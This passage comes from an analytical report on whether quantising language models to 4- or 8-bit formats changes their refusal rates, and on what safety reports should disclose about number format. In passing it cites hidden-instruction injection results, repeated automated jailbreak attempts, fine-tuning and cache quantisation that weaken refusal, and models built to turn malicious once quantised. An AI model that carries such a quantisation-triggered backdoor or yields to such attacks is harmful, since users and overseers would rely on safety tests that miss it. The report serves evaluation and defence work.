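| Compliance with harmless requests (%) | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Size of the weights (GiB) | 934 | 469 | 274 |

A redirected reply, which Reflection calls a pivot, does not fulfil the request but gives real help with something else, such as safety resources.

### How Reflection made the NVFP4 build

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called the router selects a few of them for each token. The model uses only about 23 billion of its weights for each token.

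The NVFP4 build rounds only the experts and their inputs to 4 bits. The attention layers, the few ordinary feed-forward layers, the embeddings and the output layer stay in BF16, and the router uses 32 bits. The build still averages about 4.7 bits per weight, which implies that roughly 98% of the weights are in NVFP4.

Reflection made both smaller builds from the finished BF16 model without further training. For FP8, it rounded each number to the nearest FP8 value. For NVFP4, it chose the scale of each block with NVIDIA's Local Hessian algorithm, which minimises the error in a layer's output instead of the error in the weights. The calibration data were 1,000 records, each 32,768 tokens long, of AI agents working mostly on software engineering. These records probably contain few refusals, so the calibration may have done little to preserve refusal behaviour in particular.

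Reflection compared several recipes by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. If $P(i)$ is the original's probability for token $i$ and $Q(i)$ the build's, the divergence at one step is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability. The released build averaged 0.029 over 2.1 million tokens from agent records outside the calibration set. For a choice between two tokens, that is about the divergence between a 50:50 and a 62:38 split.

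Plain rounding gave a divergence of 0.0315 and Four Over Six gave 0.0308. Quantising the ordinary feed-forward layers as well raised the released recipe's divergence from 0.0290 to 0.0308 and saved only 0.5% of the memory, so Reflection left them in BF16. It also ran ten capability tests on each recipe, but individual scores varied by up to 3.2 points with no clear pattern.

The choice of recipe was therefore based on divergence in agent records, and none of the comparisons included refusal. Loss of likelihood did not predict compliance in Kaya's experiment, so without the separate test, low divergence on coding sessions would have been weak evidence about refusal.

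The finished NVFP4 build scored below the original on 16 of 22 benchmarks and above it on four, with an average loss of 0.45 points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the small loss in ability is probably real.

### How precise the refusal rates are

The refusal test covers 15 categories of harm, with 100 human-written conversations in each. Sixty of these have a single request and are split equally among clearly harmless, borderline but acceptable, borderline but harmful, and clearly harmful requests. The other 40 average three turns, and each includes at least one harmful request. Each model responded to every conversation three times at a temperature of 1. An automated judge classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of a sample of 600.

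These numbers imply between 1,050 and about 2,250 harmful requests in total. Reflection gives no intervals for the rates and does not report churn, but its per-category figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the average change. The change from BF16 to NVFP4 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the 15 categories. The average change of −0.4 points therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 and a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to +0.4. This treats the categories as independent measurements, which may make the interval slightly too narrow.

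By the same calculation, the 8-bit build refused 0.8 points more often than the original, with an interval of about +0.2 to +1.4. The NVFP4 build was therefore closer to the original on harmful requests than the 8-bit build was.

A shift of several points in the average refusal rate is therefore unlikely for this build and this set of prompts. This is stronger evidence of stability than Kaya could obtain for any small 4-bit model, but it may depend on Beam's size and on the layers that Reflection left in BF16. The result may not apply to other developers' NVFP4 builds of Beam, which could quantise more of the model.

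Reflection's own training changed refusal rates much more than rounding did. Reinforcement learning for safety raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, in relative terms. A later stage, which merged this safety-trained model with one trained for other abilities, lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

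### What the average can hide

Refusal fell in eight categories under NVFP4, rose in five and stayed the same in two. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Beam refused or redirected in the categories with the largest changes and in the two that concern biological and chemical weapons.

| Category | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | Change, BF16 to NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 91.6 | 92.5 | 88.3 | −3.3 |
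| Violence and incitement | 88.8 | 89.8 | 86.5 | −2.3 |
| Fraud and deception | 92.4 | 90.9 | 90.5 | −1.9 |
| Biological weapons | 83.3 | 83.8 | 82.1 | −1.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 | +1.6 |
| Adult sexual content | 96.0 | 97.0 | 98.3 | +2.3 |

For illegal activities, the share of requests that Beam neither refused nor redirected rose from 8.4% to 11.7%, a relative increase of about 40%. But each category has only about 70 to 150 harmful requests, so the change amounts to two to five requests. The most extreme of 15 random values typically lies about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, and this one lies 1.9 away. Chance is enough to explain the increase, although a larger test of this category would be worthwhile.

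The average also combines clearly harmful requests with borderline ones. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of the borderline ones. If the argument about decision margins is right, more changes should occur among the borderline requests, but Reflection does not give these two rates by format. The average could understate a fall in the borderline rate because it includes many requests with large margins.

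Incoherent replies are less of a concern. The judge had a separate label for them, and Reflection counted them as failures on both harmful and harmless requests. If NVFP4 had often produced them, the success rates on both kinds of request should have fallen, but compliance with harmless requests rose slightly.

### Which build the other safety tests covered

Reflection's headline figures, 88.9% refusal and 81.5% compliance, are for the BF16 version. But Reflection calls the NVFP4 checkpoint "the one we serve" when describing a small draft model that speeds up Beam's output. Because Reflection tested both versions, readers can see that the discrepancy hardly matters here. The NVFP4 figures are within a point of the BF16 ones.

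The other safety tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* do not name Beam's format. The table lists some of them.

| Test | Size | Result for Beam |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology requests (BioTIER) | 398 prompts, three runs | 64.6% refused |
| Ordinary requests from real users (WildChat) | 100,000 prompts | 2.3% refused, 1.1% redirected |
| Pressure from a malicious user on an agent | 110 scenarios, ten runs each | 14.5% harmful compliance |
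| Hidden instructions in material an agent reads (MirrorDojo) | 949 episodes | 3.1% of attacks succeeded |

Reflection does give the format of one judge in its biology tests, an 8-bit version of the model GLM-5.2. It also gives confidence intervals for its 320 automated audits of whether Beam evades human control, but not for its refusal rates.

BioTIER would be a good test to repeat in each number format. Beam refused about two-thirds of the high-risk prompts, so many of them may be close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

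Tests with repeated attacks could also reveal small shifts in refusal behaviour. The security company Gray Swan made up to 200 automated attempts per scenario to get harmful help from Beam. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is $1-(1-p)^{200}$. This chance is 63% when $p$ is 0.5% and 70% when $p$ is 0.6%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in $p$ would be invisible in the average refusal rate but would noticeably improve a persistent attacker's odds.

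### Models released in 4 bits

Developers rounded most of the weights in some models before finishing training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models with 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI did post-training, the stage that teaches refusal, with the expert weights already in MXFP4. The experts hold more than 90% of the parameters, and rounding them lets the larger model fit on one 80-gigabyte chip.

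The finished gpt-oss models have no 16-bit original in the usual sense. Converting their weights to BF16 only stores the same rounded values in more space. BF16 represents each value exactly, because each is a 4-bit element times a power of two. Comparing the MXFP4 and BF16 files would test the software and arithmetic, not how rounding affected refusal.

When a model is quantised after training, its safety tuning cannot compensate for the rounding error. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse with the error already present, so the training could adapt to it. To measure the effect of that choice, a researcher would have to repeat the same post-training in BF16 and compare the results.

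OpenAI's main safety tables give results for each model without naming a format. They presumably describe the released MXFP4 weights, but the weight format does not determine the precision of the activations or the cache. The results also depend on the prompts. On the standard set of disallowed requests, the larger model avoided unsafe output at least 96.7% of the time in every category. On a harder set that resembles real conversations, it scored 69.2% on non-violent illicit requests, compared with 100% on the standard set. OpenAI considers the standard set too easy to measure further progress, and it would be equally poor at detecting small differences between hosts.

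Other developers have also released 4-bit models. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page describes Moonshot AI's model as natively quantised to 4-bit integers, with "lossless" reductions in memory use and latency. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has expert layers in MXFP4, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

Two models with MXFP4 experts can behave very differently. In Reflection's tests without a protective prompt, instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded against gpt-oss-120b in 32.5% of MirrorDojo episodes and against Kimi K3 in none. Gpt-oss-120b did better on harmful requests, refusing or redirecting 84% on average across Reflection's 15 categories, compared with 75% for Kimi K3. The models also differ in age, size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of MXFP4, but it does show that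 knowing a model's format gives little idea of how safe it is.

NVIDIA has adapted some of its Nemotron models to NVFP4 by distillation, which trains the rounded model to reproduce the original's token probabilities. These models have a higher-precision version for comparison, but a difference in refusal could come from either the rounding or the extra training. Distillation only corrects differences that appear in the training text, so if that text contains few harmful requests, the rounded model could match the original closely on ordinary text and still refuse less often. Distilling a 16-bit copy on the same text would show how much of any difference came from the training alone.

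### Repackaged builds

Others can quantise a model again after its developer releases it in 4 bits. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a third-party build of Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights in groups of 128 and 8-bit activations. Its example configuration also uses an 8-bit key-value cache. MXFP4 has a separate scale for every 32 weights, so regrouping them in blocks of 128 usually means rounding some of them again. VESSL AI states that it did the quantisation and evaluation itself, while the underlying model belongs to Moonshot.

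Even converting between MXFP4 and NVFP4 can add error, although both use the same 4-bit elements. Suppose an MXFP4 block of weights has a scale of 1 and its largest values are 4, 3 and 1. NVFP4 could store these exactly by keeping the scale at 1. But a converter that recalculates the scale using the usual NVFP4 procedure maps the largest value to 6, which gives a scale of 0.6875 after rounding (ignoring the tensor scale). The three values then become 4.125, 2.75 and 1.03.

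Some repackaged builds do not work at all. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines such quantised files in public registries and why they fail. It also cites research showing that people can design models in which quantisation triggers malicious behaviour, including in the GGUF format. Even an excellent safety test of the 16-bit version of such a model could find nothing wrong.

Repeating the conversion is one way to check a published file. According to *Broken on Arrival*, Liu and Tsai tested whether they could recreate public GGUF files bit for bit from the publishers' full-precision files. A match confirms where the weights came from, but not whether the conversion changed refusal behaviour, which can happen without any tampering.

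### Testing whether a host serves the reference model

Someone who uses a model through a hosting company usually cannot inspect its weights and has to judge it from its replies. In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed model equality testing, which compares the distribution of a host's replies with that of a reference model's replies to the same prompts. The test uses many replies because individual ones can differ by chance.

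*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply from the host for each prompt. The auditor generates many replies with the reference model and ranks the host's reply among them by score. If the host is running the same model, its reply should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its ranks cluster in one part across many prompts, the host is probably running something else. One of the paper's experiments replaced a growing share of replies from Gemma 2 9B with replies from a 4-bit version, to measure how reliably different tests detected the substitution.

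A host that quantises only some of its traffic is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many queries an audit then needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of requests that go to the 4-bit copy and $q$ the chance that one of its replies reveals the substitution. The chance that $m$ queries reveal nothing is about $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. To keep it below $\delta$, the auditor needs

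$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

queries. If half of the requests go to the 4-bit copy and 10% of its replies reveal the substitution, about 60 queries are enough for a 95% chance of detection. The value of $q$ has to be compared with the false-alarm rate, which was about 5% in these experiments.

The same work found that prompts allowing many different continuations worked best for detection, and that 4-bit copies of larger models were easier to detect. Larger models usually lose less accuracy when quantised, so a build that is easy to detect has not necessarily lost much accuracy.

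A mismatch does not identify its cause either. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models, and points out that an auditor who sees only the replies cannot tell a substituted model from an undisclosed search tool or another change in the serving software. *Broken on Arrival* also cites a study that found such checks unreliable when the host had quantised the model or replaced it for only some requests.

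*Token Arena* (2026) turns the comparison into a score for each host. It compares token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those from the developer's own service:

$$F = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}}{Z}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. A score of 99.5 or more counts as faithful, and one below 95 as "quantized or modified". Hosts that disclose quantisation face no penalty. If the developer doesn't serve the model itself, the reference is the most faithful full-precision host available. That rule fits gpt-oss poorly because the developer's own weights are already in 4 bits.

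All these methods measure whether outputs differ, but they do not measure safety. A host could pass on ordinary prompts and still answer harmful requests more often. An auditor could apply the same statistics to borderline harmful prompts and compare refusal labels instead of text, but this would require more queries because most differences in wording do not change the label.

### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

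Developers can also check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that users had no easy way to find out. The company's first verifier tested tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or another program.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. Every tool call from Moonshot's own service and from the host Fireworks had the correct structure, compared with 95.7% of calls from AtlasCloud and 87.1% from Parasail. However, the model made 1,703 calls on Fireworks and 1,958 on Moonshot's main service, so a host can have a perfect score for the structure of its calls and still differ in how often the model makes them.

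These differences are unlikely to come from ordinary 4-bit rounding of a 16-bit original, because Moonshot released the model in 4-bit integers. The serving software is a more likely cause. The open-source program vLLM scored 87.2% in the same test. For earlier Kimi K2 models, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions with updated chat templates, the rules that arrange messages and special markers before the model reads them. Xie and colleagues found that templates can also affect refusal. Set-up matters for the gpt-oss models too, which OpenAI trained on its own message format. OpenAI warns that hosts must use that format properly to get the best results.

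Moonshot has since expanded the verifier. It reports widespread differences between hosts in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, and traces many of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings. The new version has six checks, which cover sampling settings, reading text in images, questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. The mathematics check uses AIME 2025 with up to 98,304 tokens per reply, because long replies expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. Counathe and colleagues' results with NVFP4 support that choice.

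None of the six checks tests refusal. A host could pass them all and still refuse more or fewer harmful requests than Moonshot's own service. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a few hundred short refusal prompts would add little to the running time.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

A developer's own service can also differ from the model it tested. In August and September 2025, several faults lowered the quality of replies from Anthropic's Claude models. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said that one fault occurred between 5 August and 4 September and that the company never intentionally lowers quality because of demand.

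InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A configuration error corrupted some replies, and a compiler bug interfered with selecting the most likely tokens. The faults produced different symptoms on each of the three types of chip on which Anthropic was running Claude.

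The compiler bug involved number formats, but not quantisation. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the model computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as most likely. As a simplified example, suppose one step uses the highest score, 20.05 in 32 bits, as a cut-off. BF16 stores that score as 20.0, so a later step that compares the BF16 value with the cut-off would discard the highest-scoring token.

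This mismatch also led engineers to a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced speed.

If the discarded token had been the first word of a refusal, the model would have had to open its reply differently. It is unknown whether this changed Claude's refusal rate, because neither the summary nor InfoQ gives refusal rates for the affected period. According to the summary, Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults were in the serving system, so testing the same weights elsewhere would not have revealed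 them. In response, Anthropic made its evaluations more sensitive and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

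## What evaluation reports should state about number format

A safety result applies to the model people use only if the developer tested the build it serves, or measured how the tested build differs from the served one. Some current standards require developers to identify the version they tested, but do not make clear whether this includes its number format.

### Existing standards and guidance

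McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts.

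STREAM's criterion on model versions comes closest to covering quantisation. Developers must state which instances of the model they tested and "whether any instances were identical to the version ultimately deployed". For full marks, those who tested only other instances must also estimate how the capabilities of those instances differ from the deployed version's. An NVFP4 copy is not identical to its BF16 original, so a strict grader would apply this criterion to it. However, STREAM's summary checklist does not mention number formats, and its sample answer distinguishes versions of an invented model, Apex 2.7, by date and safeguards. A developer could follow that sample, test the BF16 weights and serve an NVFP4 copy under the same version name.

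The omission matters less for the capability tests that STREAM covers than for refusal tests. Rounding usually makes a model slightly less capable, so a test of the original tends to overstate how much a 4-bit copy could help someone make a weapon, which is an error on the cautious side. But rounding can make a model refuse more or less often, so a refusal test of the original could err in either direction.

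Outsiders have already used STREAM to grade published reports. Tom Reed, one of STREAM's authors, and two colleagues applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A criterion on number format would be at least as easy to grade as most of the existing ones, since the grader would only need to check whether the report gives the format.

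Government guidance also concentrates on capabilities. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, requested comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. Researchers at Princeton University quote the draft as focusing on "using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. They urged NIST to widen the scope in the final version. Refusal and number format would both fit within that wider scope.

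Other institutes give broader advice. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers each step of an automated test, from choosing an objective to debugging the code. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends documenting "metrics, datasets, and evaluation protocols" and stating the context of use a result is meant to inform. A careful evaluator could report the number format under "protocols", but one who had never thought about quantisation would have no reason to.

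The European Union's rules are closer to law. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks recognise that their assessments should cover the surrounding software and "the computing resources available at inference" (when the finished model is run), as far as they can foresee them. The phrase suggests the amount of computation more than its precision, though a developer who serves a 4-bit copy to save computation could reasonably read it as covering both. The transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date.

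The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow it or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to begin a year later.

Microsoft and NVIDIA address compressed models more directly in a joint paper on open-weight models, announced in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). They warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). They advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file is the one its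 publisher released. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. This advice is for organisations that download models and does not cover what developers should put in a safety report.

### MLPerf's rules on number formats

Hardware makers faced a similar problem earlier. In MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, companies compete to run the same models as fast as possible, and without restrictions a company could win by rounding more coarsely than its rivals. The closed division's rules therefore limit companies to approved number formats and a supplied set of calibration data, and forbid retraining the model. Companies must publicly describe their quantisation method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The quantised model must reach a set share of the reference model's accuracy, usually 99% or 99.9%.

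The public description would work well in safety reports, but the accuracy target would not in its present form. Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of clearly harmful requests. A build that keeps 99% of that rate refuses 98.5%, so it would pass even though it complies with 1.5% of these requests instead of 0.5%, three times as many. A build that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also pass. A target for refusal would need to limit the change in refusal rate in percentage points, in both directions, and apply separately to harmful and harmless requests.

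### A minimum statement

None of these documents lists what a reader needs to know about a build, so the statement in the table is a proposal. It borrows from STREAM's rule on versions, MLPerf's public description of the method and the signed files that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend. The entries describe an invented model, to show how little space the statement takes.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
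| Checkpoint | Version name, release date and hash of the weight files |
| Weights | NVFP4: blocks of 16, E4M3 block scales, one 32-bit scale per tensor |
| Activations | NVFP4, with the tensor scale fixed in advance |
| Key-value cache | 8-bit floating point (E4M3) |
| Parts at higher precision | Attention, embeddings and output layer in BF16 |
| Method | GPTQ with 512 samples from a named public dataset, no further training |
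| Software and hardware | Serving program and version, attention routine, chip type and number, largest batch |
| Prompt and decoding | Chat template, system prompt, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, limit of 4,096 tokens, three replies per prompt |
| Judge | Model, version, number format and instructions |
| Use | Served to all users since release |

### Identifying the build

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so anyone who downloads the weights can check that they have the tested ones. A matching hash is strong evidence that they do, but files with different hashes can hold the same model. For example, unpacking gpt-oss's MXFP4 weights into BF16 changes the hash but keeps exactly the same values. A signature also identifies the publisher, and NVIDIA already signs each model it distributes in its NIM software packages.

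A signature does not show how often the model refuses, and Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that behavioural tests cannot identify a file. People can design models that misbehave only once quantised, so testing the original is not enough to clear its quantised copies.

Format names omit a lot of detail. Kaya made four builds of Qwen2.5 3B that many users would call "4-bit", and their shifts after a supplied opening differed by more than chance would explain. The default integer build shifted by 6.2 percentage points and one that mixed 4-bit and 6-bit layers shifted by 8.0, while the MXFP4 build barely shifted. Meta tested a modified version of MXFP4 with blocks of 16, which differs from a standard MXFP4 build in block size and type of scale.

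Labels on download sites are no substitute for stating the number format in the report. The Hugging Face page for one NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has "NVFP4", a 4-bit format, in the model's name but "8-bit precision" among its tags, possibly because such files usually pack two 4-bit values into each byte. A reader who relied on the tag would get the format wrong.

Reports should state the number formats of activations and the cache separately from that of the weights. Xu and colleagues weakened refusal in Mistral 7B by quantising only its cache, so a report that gave only the model's weight format would have been accurate but misleading.

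Listing the layers kept at higher precision lets another developer reproduce the build, but readers should not take it as a sign of safety. In Kaya's experiment, the mixed build used extra bits for some layers and still shifted at least as much as the plain one. The 1.8-point gap between the two builds may be chance, since they share most of their rounded weights.

The report should name the rounding method, even when two methods appear equally good. NVIDIA compared two ways of choosing NVFP4 scales for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Searching for the scale with the smallest average error reduced the error in the weights by 27.1% relative to Four Over Six, but did not consistently improve benchmark results. A developer who reported only the smaller weight error would therefore tell readers little about the model's behaviour. The report should also name the calibration data and state whether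 the quantisation process involved any training, since fine-tuning on just ten harmless examples greatly weakened refusal in Chen and colleagues' quantised Llama 2.

### Recording how the test ran

The statement needs to include the version of the serving program and the routines it used, since Verma changed more than half of one model's replies just by switching the attention routine. Kaya gives the exact version of the conversion software, mlx-lm 0.32.2. Kaya also sent prompts to llama.cpp as token numbers rather than text, so that the program could not add its own markers around the user's message. Few evaluators take this precaution, which prevents a whole class of accidental differences.

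A prompt can change between runs even if nobody edits it. Llama 3.2's chat template contains a date, which Kaya fixed so that all runs received the same text. Otherwise, an original model tested on Monday and a quantised build tested on Tuesday could have received slightly different prompts, and a borderline refusal might have changed for a reason unrelated to rounding.

Whether a model reasons before it answers can affect its safety far more than its number format does. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS, a test with 500 dangerous prompts on which a lower risk score is better. Before any safety training by Scale AI, the model scored 56.4 with reasoning off and 25.8 with it on. This 30.6-point difference is larger than any shift that Kaya measured. A build tested with reasoning on but served with it off to save time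 would be much less safe than reported, however carefully the developer had chosen the scales.

The judge is a model too, and someone may have quantised it. McCaslin and colleagues require a report to name the grading model and describe any modifications, which should include rounding. Trouble starts when the judge changes between the two tests. Let $R$ be the true refusal rate, $a$ the share of refusals that the judge recognises and $b$ the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. The measured rate is

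$$\hat R = aR + b(1-R).$$

Suppose the tested model refuses 90% of prompts in both tests, but the old build of the judge recognises 95% of refusals and the new build recognises 90%. The measured refusal rate falls by 4.5 percentage points although the tested model has not changed. An evaluator who upgrades the judge therefore needs to relabel the old replies with the new build.

The last entry in the statement, on whether users receive the tested build, is the most likely to change after the test. Outside evaluators often work before release, when the developer may not have chosen its serving format. SecureBio, which assesses biosecurity risks, has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, under practices that extend AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. A practical solution is for the evaluator to record which build it received and for the developer to add, on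 release, whether users receive that build.

### Reporting the result

A report needs only four counts to summarise a paired comparison. In Kaya's jailbreak test, Llama 3.2 3B and its integer 4-bit build both complied with 126 prompts and both declined 207. The original alone complied with another 54, and the 4-bit build alone complied with another 13. From these counts, a reader can work out both compliance rates, the difference between them, the share of prompts on which the two models differed, and a confidence interval.

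The report should give the same counts for a null comparison with no 4-bit rounding. For a hosted model, if an evaluator can run only one such comparison, a second run of the original is a better choice than an 8-bit build because it measures only the variation from sampling and batch size.

Four counts are enough when each version answers every prompt once. With several sampled replies per prompt, an evaluator can separate a consistent shift from differences between prompts. NIST found, in a publication called AI 800-3, that a family of statistical models known as generalised linear mixed models often measures the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current techniques. Its illustration used 22 language models and three tests of ability. For refusal, one such model would be

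$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \mu + u_j + (\beta + v_j)\,x,$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $j$, and $x$ is 0 for the original and 1 for the build. The term $u_j$ describes how readily the original refuses that prompt compared with others. The average effect of the build is $\beta$, and $v_j$ is the extra effect on prompt $j$.

If $\beta$ is −0.3 and $v_j$ is zero, a prompt that the original refuses 90% of the time falls to 87%, while one refused half the time falls to 43%. This matches the expectation that borderline prompts move most. A build with $\beta$ near zero and widely spread values of $v_j$ has changed many individual refusals without changing the average. Estimating that spread takes several replies per prompt, because one cannot tell from a single reply whether the probability changed or the result was chance.

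For every result on harmful requests, reports should give a matching result on harmless requests and a count of incoherent replies. Scale AI tests each dangerous or improper request alongside a similar legitimate one. Reports should label incoherent replies separately because such replies can look like a loss of refusal, as in Agnihotri and colleagues' audit.

### The statement for one published test

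Scale AI's post about the FORTRESS test is a useful example because its readers are organisations that run open-weight models themselves, and it links to a 4-bit build. The table completes the minimum statement using information from the post.

| Item | Given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with a link to NVIDIA's NVFP4 files | Hash; identity of the safety-trained weights |
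| Weights | "NVFP4" in the name of the linked files | Format of the tested weights, before and after training |
| Activations and cache | – | Both formats |
| Parts at higher precision | – | All |
| Method | Safety training in several stages | How anyone quantised the trained model, if they did |
| Software and hardware | – | All |
| Prompt and decoding | Reasoning on or off | Temperature, token limit, system prompt |
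| Judge | – | Model, format and agreement with humans |
| Use | – | Whether any customer runs the tested weights |
| Result | Risk and over-refusal before and after training | Interval, repeat run, share of incoherent replies |

Without the number format, readers cannbe sure how much of the improvement came from training. With reasoning on, the risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3 after Scale AI's training, and over-refusal on 500 harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Developers normally train in a higher-precision format than NVFP4. If the "before" scores came from the linked NVFP4 files and the "after" scores from a 16-bit model, both changes would reflect the format as well as the training. In Kaya's tests of smaller models, changing the format alone sometimes moved over-refusal by more than the 4.5 points seen here. Scale AI probably used one format throughout, in which case adding a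 sentence to say so would remove the doubt.

The scores also depend on some unstated averaging. An over-refusal rate of 12.5% would be 62.5 of 500 prompts, so the score must combine several runs or give partial marks. Knowing the number of runs would help readers judge the precision. If 10% of the labels changed, the 95% margin for the rise in over-refusal would be roughly ±2.7 points, and the rise would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

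The same post links to a build of a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. The build's name includes the parameter count, 74 billion, and "24GB", but no number format. If all the weights fit into 24 gigabytes, they average less than 3 bits each, so most of them cannot be in a 4-bit format. Training raised the share of improper profiling requests that Bolt declined from 8% to 59%. Someone who downloads the 24-gigabyte build would want to know whether the 59% applies to weights rounded that coarsely.

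These gaps are not unusual, and the post gives more than many do by reporting over-refusal alongside risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* goes much further, giving refusal rates for all three released formats.

### Cost

Testing every build takes time, but a basic refusal test is small. It needs about 620 harmful prompts for a margin of ±5 points at 18% churn, plus the same number of harmless ones, for a total of about 1,240. According to a model card hosted by FriendliAI, an 8-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B produced about 167 tokens per second when handling four requests at once. At that speed, 1,240 replies of 384 tokens would take about 48 minutes, plus the time to judge them. For comparison, Scale AI's whole training run for Bolt took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186.

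Reasoning models take longer to test. If each reply ran to 32,768 tokens, the same test would take almost three days on that machine. An evaluator could shorten the test by using fewer prompts and accepting a wider margin, as long as the report states the margin.

The same model card shows how many builds one person can make. Its author compared 97 quantised versions of Qwen3.8-27B in NVFP4 and two 8-bit formats, some with quantised activations and some without. The ranking score multiplies two measures of speed and divides by the KL divergence from the original, but does not include refusal. Testing all 97 for refusal would take about 78 hours at the speed given above, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company.

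At 80% power, about 19 of the 97 builds would fail an equivalence test by chance even if rounding had no effect. Raising the power to 95% would reduce the expected number of false failures to about five, but would require about 940 harmful prompts per build instead of 620.

### Trade secrets

A company that serves a closed model may object to reporting its number format because the format gives competitors clues about its costs and hardware. This objection is weak for open-weight models, since anyone can read the weight format from the files. It is stronger for the activations, the cache and the serving software.

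Tiered disclosure would address much of the concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), written for tests of biological risks, puts the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations in a public tier. A second tier shares in-depth methods with trusted networks, and a third reserves specific vulnerabilities and private datasets for private disclosure. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, similarly lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

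For number format, the public part could be a single sentence stating that the served build differs from the tested one and how much refusal changed, with an uncertainty interval. An outside evaluator would see the recipe and confirm the comparison. Readers could not repeat the test, but they would have the number that matters most to them. A company that will not publish even this is asking readers to assume that its rounding does not affect refusal, which the evidence from small models does not justify.

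### Services that mix formats

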